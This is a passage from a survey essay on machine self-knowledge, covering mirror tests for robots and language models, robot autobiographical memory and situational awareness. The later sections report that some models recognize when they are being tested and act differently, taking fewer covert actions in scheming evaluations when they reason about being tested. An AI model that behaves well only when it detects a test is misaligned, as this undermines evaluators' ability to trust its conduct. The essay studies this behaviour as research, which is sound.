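| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 19 of 21 trials with the mirror, far above chance. Without the mirror, it had no way to see its colour but still chose correctly 11 times. Guessing would produce 11 or more correct choices about 6 per cent of the time, so it isn't surprising that one of eight models did this well. Its statements were more worrying than its score, because it named a colour for itself in every trial without a mirror, although it had seen no evidence.

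When the instructions began with a false statement that it was a robot of another colour, Claude chose correctly in only three of 21 trials, although the mirror was in view in all of them. Claude may still have recognized its reflection but trusted the instructions more, since developers use standing instructions to tell a model facts about its situation. People also get much of their conceptual self from others. GPT-5.1 scored the same with the false statement as without it.

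Weaker models often named their own colour correctly but failed to choose the right cube. Gemma 4 26B named its colour at some point in about 90 per cent of the ordinary mirror trials but chose the right cube in only 57 per cent. Ministral 3 14B named its colour in 67 per cent but chose correctly in only 10 per cent, mostly because it seldom finished within the 100-step limit. Scoring only the choice of cube therefore understates how often these models connected the reflection with themselves, at least in words.

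The successes also need careful interpretation. The instructions told each model to identify "your own body color using mirror evidence", so this test resembles tier 1 of MirrorBench, where the model knows that there is a mirror. With only one figure in the reflection, the model could identify itself without comparing any movements, by reasoning that a mirror shows whoever stands in front of it and that it was standing there. This is roughly Mitchell's second account. Training also exposes models to a great deal of text about mirrors, as Ziliotto and colleagues acknowledge, which is hard to reconcile with de Waal's rule against prior training.

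Ziliotto and colleagues added other robots so that a model would have to find the reflection that moved when it did. Three models did well, but the results are noisy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 among other robots and only 0.43 alone, although being alone should be easier. In a fifth condition, with clutter and a partly hidden reflection, Claude scored 0.48 and no other model exceeded 0.24. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute the low scores to the poorer view, but they had also changed the instructions, which now told the model to explore the room and observe the other robots but did not ask for its own colour.

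### Mirrors without a self

If the failures are mostly spatial, models should also have trouble with mirrors when the task does not involve themselves, and they do. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo et al., 2026) asked ten vision-language models more than 14,000 questions about photographs that contained reflections. The models often could not tell whether they were seeing an object directly or in a mirror, or which real object a reflection belonged to, even though the researchers had outlined the mirrors. Some models have even more basic problems with orientation. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho et al., 2025) found that leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably tell how far a picture had been rotated.

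MirrorBench and *MIRROR on the Wall* tested models from spring 2026 or earlier. The closest evidence for a newer model comes from *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and four systems designed for robots. The systems had to handle objects, for instance by stacking blocks, in simulated scenes with and without mirrors. Despite its title, the paper did not test self-recognition.

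GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 65 per cent of its 40 trials without a mirror, 62.5 per cent with one upright mirror and 47.5 per cent when the table top was a mirror. The other four systems' success rates fell much further, one of them from 66.7 per cent to 4.2 per cent on the mirrored table. Some of these systems seemed to reach for reflected objects, much as the models in MirrorBench reached for the reflected body. The mirrors were also obstacles, but two of the systems failed less often when Liu and colleagues put dull panels in the mirrors' places.

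In a separate test, a panel hid the cups and blocks from the main camera, which could see only their reflections. With the original instructions, GPT-6 Astra touched the real cups in all five trials but completed the task only once, and telling it about the mirror did not help. Its wrist cameras could still see some of the objects directly, so it may not have used the reflections. Using them would not show that it could recognize itself, since monkeys and grey parrots use mirrors to find hidden objects but fail the mark test.

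## The self over time and in the eyes of others

A mirror shows a robot's body only as it is at that moment. Neisser's extended self also includes a past and a future, and his interpersonal self depends on live interaction with someone else.

### A past and a future of one's own

An extended self involves storing past states, recognizing a past state as one's own, and expecting a future of one's own. Almost any computer, including unit 14 and a time-aware camera, can store past states.

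Recognizing a past state as one's own takes more than a record of it. *Synthesizing the temporal self* (Prescott and Dominey, 2024) explains that the psychologist Endel Tulving, who began the study of episodic memory, followed William James in holding that people must place a remembered event in their own past. A machine does something similar if it treats a record of its own past differently from an identical record of another machine's past. Suppose a log shows a bin slipping from a gripper with a worn rubber pad. Unit 14 should hold the next bin more tightly if the gripper was its own, but it has no reason to if the gripper was unit 9's, because the log would then contain no information about unit 14's grip.

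Unit 14 might also predict that its battery will run down by three o'clock, and go to charge at two. It uses the prediction to control its own body, so the prediction is part of a self-model that covers the next few hours. This expectation of a future is implicit, since the robot need not think of the machine with the flat battery as itself. An agent trained by reward may lack even this, since its policy can produce actions that lead to later reward without predicting anything.

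Suppose developers erase an agent's memory after every episode, as with a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh. Within an episode, the agent may remember its actions and plan ahead. It keeps no record of events between episodes, although its policy still reflects its training. It could still know facts about its past if, for instance, somebody told it that it had helped the same customer on Tuesday. Prescott and Dominey count such facts as a form of autobiographical memory, even though they include no remembered scene.

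When an agent can be copied, it becomes unclear what "own" refers to. If the developers copied unit 14's memory into a new robot, unit 31, the new robot would have a record of dropping a bin before its body was in use. The record would help predict how unit 31 takes corners, because the same policy drives both robots, but it would be a poor guide to unit 31's gripper, which has a new pad. Unit 9's records would be just as good for predicting cornering. A person has one body and one set of dispositions, which stay together for life, but a program with many copies has at least two candidates for its past, the history of this body and the history of the policy. Which one is relevant depends on the prediction it is making.

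### Robots that remember

*The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self* (Pointeau and Dominey, 2017) describes a memory system for the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Before and after each action, the system stored a snapshot of the scene, along with the time and who did what to which object. It collected 18,838 entries between November 2012 and May 2016. The robot also drew general knowledge from these entries. It learned what "east" meant by comparing where objects ended up whenever somebody used the word, and what an action does by comparing the snapshots before and after. It could then simulate an action and check the prediction against the real result.

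People could question the iCub robot about its past. In one conversation about repairing an electronic card, it gave the date of its first lesson, 13 March 2014, and named people who had been present, saying of one, "He taught me hold, and it worked." But Pointeau and Dominey write that volunteers gave these lessons to a different robot, a Nao, and that the records were then used in conversations with the iCub. If so, the iCub was saying "me" about lessons that another robot had received. Even if the iCub had received the lessons itself, a rule that replaces the robot's name in the database with "me" would be enough to produce the sentence. Pointeau and Dominey acknowledge that their robot lacks a reflective capability: it does not reason about a model of itself as a whole.

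Children seem to acquire these abilities in a different order. Prescott and Dominey write that a sense of a persisting self emerges at about 18 to 24 months and lets children remember single events as their own. Children can arrange events on a timeline only from about age four. The iCub could date an event to the day, yet in 2024 Prescott and Dominey wrote that nobody had specifically modelled the persistence of the self in a robot. They discuss a theory that people infer this persistence from signals inside the body, which are steadier and more rhythmic than those from outside. A robot could perhaps use its battery level and motor temperatures in the same way.

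*Memory and mental time travel in humans and social robots* (Prescott, Camilleri and colleagues, 2019) describes another iCub system, which reconstructs what it has sensed rather than retrieving a stored copy. The system compressed each face, voice or touch into a few numbers, from which it could rebuild an approximation of the original. It identified kinds of touch, such as a poke or a caress, with 95 per cent accuracy, and actions on objects with 75 per cent. It could also blend the faces of two people it had met into an invented face, so the same process served for recall and for a simple kind of imagination.

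However, the system learned each face from about 400 images, whereas an episodic memory is of something that happened once. Prescott and colleagues call this a major unsolved problem for their method. The system could recall who had performed which action, but according to Prescott and Dominey it did not specifically encode how the event related to the robot itself. They also describe a later humanoid, ARMAR-III, that answered ordinary questions about past events but answered less well as it stored more of them.

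Subagdja and Tan (2017), in *Towards a Brain Inspired Model of Self-Awareness for Sociable Agents*, include autobiographical memory in their design for a Nao robot but only outline it. In their demonstration, a person asks whether the robot remembers somebody it met the day before. The robot first suggests a man in a green shirt. When the person says they mean the one who doesn't like the robot, it recalls somebody who was rude to it. The robot can therefore search its memory with an incomplete cue, though Subagdja and Tan give no success rates. In *Beyond Autonomy* (2019), they propose that an agent should hold several versions of itself, some past and some projected into the future. That would come closer to an extended self, but they report no new experiment and warn that a lifetime of such memories may need a lot of storage.

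### Can a machine have an interpersonal self?

Neisser's definition of the interpersonal self seems to exclude machines, because in *Five kinds of self‐knowledge* he bases it on species-specific signals of emotional rapport, and a robot belongs to no species. In *The self perceived*, Neisser (1994) adds that face-to-face interaction gives people a sense of self "very different from anything the inanimate environment can offer".

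*G. H. Mead and Martin Buber on the interpersonal self* (1994) summarizes the two parts of Neisser's account. The partners' actions "mesh appropriately", which both can perceive directly, and the partners share an emotion. A functional reading keeps only the first part. On this reading, a machine has an interpersonal self to the extent that it detects that somebody is responding to it and uses that information in the exchange. Neisser gives this reading some support in a 1995 passage, quoted by Pointeau and Dominey, where he says that we may credit an infant with an interpersonal self only if it looks for, and finds, "the social consequences of its own social behavior".

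Detecting a response differs from detecting one's own movements. A robot's hand moves almost every time the robot commands it to, and almost at once, whereas a person responds only some of the time, after a varying delay and in various ways. To detect a response, the robot would have to notice that certain events become more likely after its signals but don't follow automatically. That is not quite enough to identify a live exchange, because an automatic door responds to a robot too. In a live exchange, each side also adjusts to the other's adjustments, which interaction-aware computing does not require. For example, Unit 14 stops for a worker, the worker waves it on, and it goes. One could test whether the robot is following the exchange by replacing the worker with a video of an earlier encounter. If it is, it should detect that the waving no longer fits what it does.

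Pointeau and Dominey argue that cooperation demonstrates an interpersonal self. A person taught their iCub a musical game in which the two took turns moving objects around a table that plays sounds. The robot learned the plan from one demonstration and could repeat it with new objects and partners. Their actions fit together, but the order of moves was fixed in advance, so the robot could have played its part with somebody who never looked at it. The iCub could also tell when a person's description of their own action was false, by predicting the result and comparing it with what happened. This gives the robot information about the other person, but little about how that person is responding to it.

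The objection to the functional reading is that it leaves out emotion, which may be what Neisser cared about most. When a baby smiles back at its mother, it does more than register that one smile followed another. Prescott and colleagues' system could classify the emotion in recorded speech with 78 per cent accuracy, but recognizing an emotion is different from sharing it. If sharing an emotion requires feeling one, nobody can establish that a robot has an interpersonal self without first establishing that it feels. The restriction to one species is easier to give up, since people and dogs play together. Neisser distinguished selves by the kind of information each depends on, so the functional reading is a reasonable way to apply his idea to machines, as long as nobody takes it as evidence of feeling.

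### How one appears to somebody else

A machine reaches Rochat's Level 5 if it represents how it appears to somebody else, and represents this as that person's view, which may differ from its own. Reacting to being watched requires much less, since a robot that slows down for faces would also slow down for a face on a poster. It would be better evidence if unit 14 sounded its horn only when a worker could not see it coming. Even then, it might only have been trained to sound its horn near shelves, so a good test would use several situations that have nothing in common except what the worker can see. The same difficulty arises with language models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

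In *Beyond Autonomy*, Subagdja and Tan use hide-and-seek as an example. A robot in a good hiding place has to represent that the seeker cannot see it, and a clever seeker may anticipate where such a robot would hide. The small children who covered their eyes and thought nobody could see them had trouble representing what others could see.

Their earlier Nao robot builds representations of this kind. When it makes eye contact with somebody it knows, it first represents that it sees the person, then that the person sees it, and then that the person believes it sees them. It stops there because another step would repeat the pattern. This structure is right for Level 5, but it contains little detail. The program adds "this person sees me" automatically, without specifying what the person sees, such as a robot that looks clumsy. The robot's memory of the rude visitor has more content because it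 includes somebody's attitude towards the robot. Subagdja and Tan leave embarrassment, guilt and pride to future work.

*The Interpersonal Self*, a post about the book *Self and Other*, sets a higher standard. According to the post, people come to understand themselves by adopting others' attitudes towards them, which requires them to already have a first-person perspective and a capacity for empathy. A robot that recorded a visitor's dislike of it but carried on as before would represent the attitude without adopting it.

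Rochat links Level 5 to understanding false beliefs, and Pointeau and Dominey gave their iCub a version of the standard false-belief test. When a person playing "Sally" left the table, the robot froze one copy of its record of the scene and kept updating another while somebody else moved a toy. It then correctly reported that Sally still believed the toy was on the left. Sally's belief was about the toy. It would have been about how the robot appears to her if somebody had put a hat on the robot while she was away and the robot had reported that she would expect to find it bareheaded.

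### Guessing against "AI models like you"

Language models can be told whom they are dealing with, even though they have no body for others to see. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is about 22, and if everyone repeats this reasoning indefinitely, it is 0. A good guess therefore depends on how far one expects the others to reason.

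Kim told the models that their opponents were humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and ran each version 50 times per model, for 4,200 trials in all. A model counted as self-aware if it guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against AIs like itself than against other AIs. By this standard, 21 of the 28 passed. These are the median guesses of six of the models:

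| Model | Humans | Other AIs | AIs like you | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 | No |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 | No |

Kim measured whether a model's guess changes with the description of its opponents. A model could pass even if it treated AIs like itself the same as other AIs, as o1 did. Among the 21 models that passed, the median gap between guesses against humans and guesses against other AIs was 20 points. The gap between guesses against other AIs and guesses against AIs "like you" had a median of 0 and a mean of 1.15. The simplest explanation is that the models hold beliefs about how rational AIs and people are. A person with those beliefs would make the same guesses, which nobody would take as evidence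 that the person was an AI. A guess of about 20 against humans is sensible, since people in such experiments typically guess between 22 and 33.

Only the difference between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is relevant to self-knowledge. Twelve of the 21 models had a median of 0 in both conditions, so their medians could not fall any lower. Their averages still differed slightly, and 20 of the 21 models guessed lower on average when the opponents were "like you". GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.10 to 0.86. Kim interprets this as models ranking themselves above other AIs. But "like you" might only suggest capable opponents, and it is unclear that self-knowledge should lower the guess. If the opponents were exact copies that all picked the same number, any number would tie.

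Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite responded most strongly to the phrase, raising its median guess from 3 to 15. Kim calls this "broken" self-reference. But Flash-Lite is a small model, and a higher guess would make sense if it expected models like itself to reason less deeply than other AIs. In that case, the test would count the model's low opinion of itself as a lack of self-awareness.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round cooperation game. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that its opponent had the model's own name. The name changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, but not in a consistent direction. With the first set of instructions, most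 of the models gave less under their own name if told to put the common good first, and more if told to put themselves first. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave less in most conditions. When four copies of Sonnet 4 actually played one another for the common good, they contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more, and Long and Teplica are not sure why.

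Kim used the words "like you", which made the link to the models themselves explicit. Long and Teplica's models had to recognize their own names, and they seldom mentioned playing against themselves. In one reasoning passage, Sonnet 4 read its own name and concluded only that it was "playing against another AI". Long and Teplica did not test opponents with a different model's name, so the models may have been responding to a named opponent rather than to themselves.

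## Knowing that one is a trained artifact

In Long and Teplica's game, Claude Sonnet 4 read its own name but didn't connect it with itself. Artifact knowledge requires this connection as well as the facts, and a system could have some parts of it without the others:

- Kind. One is a thing of a certain kind, such as a robot or a computer program.
- Making. Somebody made one for a purpose. A stone also belongs to a kind, but nobody made it.
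- Training. A training process produced one's dispositions. This doesn't follow from having a maker, since engineers write a simple thermostat's rule by hand. A guide dog, on the other hand, owes many of its habits to training, although nobody built the dog.
- Self-application. One takes all of this to be true of oneself.
- Particulars. One knows details of the training, such as what the reward favoured.

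Anyone, including a system's developers or another robot, could know what kind of system it is and how it was made and trained. These facts become self-knowledge when the system applies them to itself. The system may know many or few of the details, and it needs very few to know that it is a trained artifact. An adult may likewise know that their upbringing shaped them without knowing what their parents were aiming for.

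### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry knows all along that the shopper with the torn sack is making a mess, but he stops his cart only when he realizes that he is that shopper. He argues that no description of himself can replace the word "I" in explaining why he stopped. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". In another version, Perry sees himself in a mirror and mistakes the reflection for someone else. He can point and truthfully say "he is making a mess", but he speeds up to catch the man instead of stopping.

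Perry also imagines giving lost hikers a true-or-false exam. Two hikers who trust the same guidebook could mark all the same sentences true and still disagree about where they are, as long as no sentence contained a word like "I", "here" or "now". On a similar exam about robots, unit 14 could correctly answer every question about how the developers trained unit 14 without knowing that it is unit 14.

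Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and he can't find out by learning more facts because he already knows them all. Lewis concludes that the gods lack a different sort of knowledge, which is ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

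Two robots could behave alike even though developers trained one and engineers wrote the other's controller by hand. If both robots stored a complete record of both histories, the trained robot still wouldn't know that it was a trained artifact until it worked out which history was its own.

Lewis also explains how somebody might work this out, using Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, but neither tells him who or where he is. He can also see his surroundings, so if he learns from the books that only Rudolf Lingens is in a place that looks like this, he can infer that he is Lingens. Seeing his surroundings gives him the self-locating information he needs to start with, and the books then let him infer more.

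Philosophers who see nothing special about the self in these cases compare them to knowing that Superman can fly without realizing that he is Clark Kent. Even if they are right, unit 14 still has to recognize that it is unit 14 before it can use what it knows.

### One body model, three histories

The distinction between facts and self-application leaves open whether a robot's learned model of its own body could supply artifact knowledge. An argument from shared regularities says that it could not:

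1. A sensorimotor self-model captures regularities between what an agent does and what it then senses, such as how far its hand moves after a given command.
2. Three agents could have the same body and surroundings, and so face the same regularities, even if training produced one agent's controller, an engineer wrote the second's and evolution produced the third's.
3. All three agents could therefore have the same sensorimotor self-model.
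4. To know that training produced its dispositions, an agent must represent something that distinguishes its own history from the other two.
5. A sensorimotor self-model is therefore not enough for artifact knowledge.

People can know something without being able to rule out every alternative, so one might object to requiring that the agent distinguish these histories. For example, someone can know that the milk in their fridge is fresh without checking whether a prankster has replaced it with white paint. But that person at least represents the milk as fresh, whereas a body model doesn't represent the agent's history at all and would be equally accurate whichever history was true.

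The body model could still help with self-application. Suppose unit 14 can read a live log of every robot's movements. If only the entry for unit 14 changes each time the robot moves its own arm, the robot can infer that the entry is about itself. It would then have the kind of self-locating information that Lingens got from looking around. To learn about its training, it would also need a record of that training and the ability to understand it.

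### Traces of training

A more serious objection is that training produces regularities that the other agents do not face. In unit 14's simulated warehouse, each attempt might end after exactly ten minutes or at the first collision, and the robot would then be back at the loading dock. Its skill would also change, so that it dropped most of its bins early on and hardly any later. A robot that remembered earlier attempts could learn these patterns, which a hand-coded robot would never encounter.

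However, the robot could represent a reset without representing it as training. It could predict that it will be at the dock after ten minutes, but the prediction would be just as accurate if a worker carried it back each time. Similarly, its grip might improve because somebody had replaced a worn pad. To represent these events as training, the robot would have to represent that something scored its attempts and changed its dispositions according to the scores.

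Many agents could not collect the traces. If the developers clear the robot's memory at each reset, the robot cannot compare one attempt with the next, even if its policy has adapted to the time limit, for example by rushing near the end. The resets also stop once the developers copy the finished policy into a physical robot.

The objection does show that an agent could, in principle, discover from experience that it was trained. Sahoo and colleagues describe how a system might look for the best explanation of its own behaviour. If it was equally cautious on many unrelated topics, for instance, it might conclude that somebody had trained it to be cautious. To reach that conclusion, it would need the concept of training, which the traces of training in its behaviour don't provide. Similarly, human bodies have always carried traces of evolution, but people could not recognise them as such until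 they had a theory of evolution.

### What the warehouse robot still lacks

Suppose unit 14 has an accurate model of its body and can pick out its own arm beside an identical one. To know that it is a trained artifact, it would still need:

- a category such as "robot", which it applies to the other units and could apply to itself
- a representation of people as agents who make things for purposes, and not just as obstacles
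- a concept of training that distinguishes it from programming, repair and wear
- evidence of its own training, either in a record or in memories of earlier attempts
- a link from "unit 14" in that record to the body it controls
- a way to use the information when it decides what to do

The last item distinguishes knowing a fact from storing it in a file that no process reads. If unit 14 learned that the floor in the simulator was more slippery than the real one, and understood this as a fact about its own training, it could suspect that it brakes too early and try braking later. If it only stored the sentence, it would keep braking as before.

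These steps need not come in this order, and engineers could supply many of them by connecting the robot to a language model. The robot could then explain that training had produced its driving habits. But if the language model could only read documents about unit 14 and did not influence the driving, the explanation would be no more useful to the robot than the same explanation from an engineer.

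### Language models start from the text

Language models acquire a conceptual self without having a body. They learn about AI companies and training methods from their training text, and developers add example conversations and instructions that describe what they are. This resembles how Neisser learned that he had a liver. The difficulty for a language model is connecting what it has read to itself.

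*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives an early definition of situational awareness. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers produce models like itself, can recognize which stage of development or use it is in, and has both as self-locating knowledge, meaning it knows that they apply to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medication but doesn't look for any because he doesn't know he is Brad Pitt.

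Berglund and colleagues thought the models of the time had at best weak situational awareness, so in "Taken out of context" (2023) they tested an ability that it would require. They trained models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including the facts that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The model had to combine the two facts and reply in German, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. The models failed when they had seen each description in only one form. With 300 paraphrases of each, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company. Larger models did better.

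The experiment showed that a model can turn a description of behaviour into that behaviour without seeing examples of it. But the prompt told the model which chatbot to imitate, so the model did not have to discover that a description was about itself.

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published a broader test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. It covers seven components of situational awareness, including telling whether a short text comes from a test or from real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the concern that the dataset may not measure situational awareness specifically, because scores on it correlate moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge. Some correlation is expected, since models learn about AI from the same sort of text as everything else. But questions about AI in general, like Perry's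 exam without "I", cannot show whether a model applies the answers to itself.

### Recognizing a test

Most recent work on situational awareness concerns whether models can tell that they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use. The usual score for this task is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.83, which was still below a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

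Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench* and tested 12 models, the newest from early 2026. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest tested model outscored its older ones. The source of the real conversations also affected the scores. Every model they compared rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, so the choice of transcripts could change the ranking.

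Both studies prompted models to classify transcripts, a task people can also do, as they can the stage-judgement test in AwarenessBench. Unprompted remarks about being tested are closer to first-person knowledge. Li and colleagues cite the evaluation company Apollo Research, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

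Recognizing a test can also change what a model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. This is similar to Perry stopping his cart, since a thought about one's own situation affects behaviour in both cases. But knowing that one is being tested is different from knowing that one was trained, because a job applicant can know they are being tested without being an artifact.

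### Recognizing one's own words

One might expect a model that knows what it is to recognize what it has written. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each at two lengths, about 100 and 500 words. Each model then judged whether it had written a given text. The models averaged 82.1 per cent accuracy on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones, below the 90 per cent they would have scored by always answering "no".

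When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Only four or five of them, depending on text length, ever chose themselves. For the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 per cent of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these families.

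Nine of the ten models correctly named their own family every time Bai and colleagues asked. The exception, GLM, called itself Claude half the time. GPT-5 identified itself as a GPT model, but in one case it rejected its own name on the list of authors, reasoning, "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real." A model's training text mostly predates the model, so it may contain little about that particular version.

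This failure is weak evidence about whether the models know that they are AIs. A person can know that they are a journalist and fail to recognize an unsigned paragraph they wrote last year. Some models may also have avoided claiming a text. GPT-5 once answered "no" on the grounds that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. Whether models can recognize their own writing also remains an open question, since other researchers have reported that they do so more often than chance.

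Some models can recognize their own messages within a conversation, but by role label rather than style. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text, which the model had not necessarily written, in a conversation as a message from the model, the user or the system, and asked the model who had written it. Seven of 25 open models reliably claimed only the messages in their own role. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages in its own role and at most 0.07 for the rest.

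In 13 models, including all seven that recognized their messages, the internal activations distinguished the model's own role from the other two. When the researchers edited these activations in six models, the models stopped claiming their own messages. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim the user's messages. It also affected how they played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had sent an earlier message, although nobody asked them who had sent it.

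These models have a working distinction between "mine" and "yours", which they use for more than answering questions about authorship. The distinction depends on a message's position in the conversation. If someone else writes a message and inserts it in the model's role, the model treats it as its own, just as a person with amnesia might trust a diary because it has their name on the cover.

### A theory of assistants

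Artifact knowledge also includes knowing that training produced one's own dispositions. A model could know this without knowing what its dispositions are. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know how they behave, for instance how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They correlated nine models' predictions with their measured behaviour on nine sets of tests, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

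| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its predictions about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its predictions about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its predictions about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its predictions about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
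| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general. The only consistent effect of the word "you" was that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for other AI agents. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

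The natural interpretation is that the models apply a theory of AI assistants to themselves. This is a kind of self-knowledge, but it is inadequate where individual models differ. On some of the tests, most of the measurable variation in behaviour was specific to one model, so a theory of assistants could not have predicted it.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting their behaviour on the kinds of question they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. A robot that learned its body's shape would not have this problem, because learning the length of an arm doesn't change the arm.

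### Knowledge or recitation?

A model trained to output "I am an AI" may simply be reciting the sentence. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced the sources of such sentences in two families of small models. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appeared in the 383 billion tokens (pieces of words) of general text used to train one family. It appeared about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example conversations used to turn OLMo 2, a model from the other family, into an assistant. Before this stage, OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI in 1.8 per cent of its responses, mostly when continuing a story about a chatbot. Afterwards it did so in 31.1 per cent.

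The finished assistant did not apply the description consistently. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks each speaker's turn, its references to itself as an AI fell from 33.8 to 5.2 per cent.

Šekrst's main concern is whether models' statements about consciousness are evidence of anything. For such a statement to be evidence, its "I" must refer to the system that produces it, and the state it reports must help produce it. A recording of somebody saying that it is raining is not evidence of today's weather. A model's denial that it is conscious is likewise not evidence if the model learned the denial from people who had no way to check whether it was true.

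"I am an AI" is a different case, because developers know that they are building an AI and choose the example conversations accordingly. That a model learned the sentence from them is therefore no reason to deny that it knows it is an AI. Training is less reliable for details such as the model's name. A model trained on another assistant's answers would correctly learn to call itself an AI, but might also learn to use the other assistant's name. This may be how GLM came to call itself Claude, though Bai and colleagues did not establish the cause.

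A reliable source is not enough for knowledge either, since a tape recorder can also play back an expert's sentence. Knowledge differs from recitation in what else the system does with the information. A model that knows it is an AI should draw conclusions from this that nobody taught it word for word, and should apply it when a question doesn't mention AI. By this standard, the small assistant that wrote about its walks by the river was mostly reciting. Larger models that work out that they are being tested, and change their behaviour as a result, do use information about their own situation. We can reasonably credit them with some knowledge that they are AIs, but they seem to know little about what training did to them in particular. Sceptics can reply that even these responses are learned patterns, and the evidence so far does not settle the matter.

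### AI without self-knowledge

Some researchers would prefer AI systems not to know that they are trained artifacts, because a system that recognizes a test can behave well during it and badly afterward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, without goals of its own or built-in situational awareness. Such a system could hardly explain the world without facts about how people make and train AI, so the design would most need to prevent it from applying those facts to itself.

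Sahoo and colleagues worry that better reasoning in general brings better reasoning about oneself, and that worry would apply here too. But their argument assumes that the system already has some premises about itself. A system with none would be more like Lewis's gods. It could have a complete account of its own training without knowing that it was the machine described.

Keeping a Scientist AI in that position might be difficult, since Lingens needed only his view of the library to work out who he was. If the AI could represent that it was receiving a certain question, and knew that exactly one system was receiving it, it could identify itself as that system. Its designers would therefore have to leave its name out of the training data and also prevent it from treating its inputs as information about its own circumstances.

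## Which level a behavioural test or a probe can detect

The designers of a Scientist AI would want to check that it had not worked out which system it was. They would need a test that a system without this knowledge would fail. Such tests are hard to find, because a system can pass most tests of self-knowledge with less of it than they are meant to detect. It is therefore safest to treat a pass as evidence of only the lowest level of self-knowledge that would be enough to pass.

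*Learning Shared Dynamics with Meta-World Models* (2018) defines self-awareness as an agent's ability to unify its concepts of itself in two environments, and treats two corresponding versions of the video game Pong as a mirror test. But an agent could pass by learning which paddle "up" moves in each version, which is only a match between actions and effects, Rochat's Level 1. In *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025), simulated agents must detect both their bodies and their reflections, which an agent could do by picking out everything that moves when it acts.

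A failure is also hard to interpret, because it may come from poor eyesight, lack of motive or clumsiness. Meertens and colleagues point out that crows and octopuses differ so much in their movements and social lives that one fixed set of tests could not measure both fairly. The same goes for a language model and a swarm of delivery robots. *Robot in the mirror* divides the mark test into its component abilities and recommends studying how a subject reaches for the mark. A robot that reaches for its own forehead and misses has a different problem from one that reaches for the mirror.

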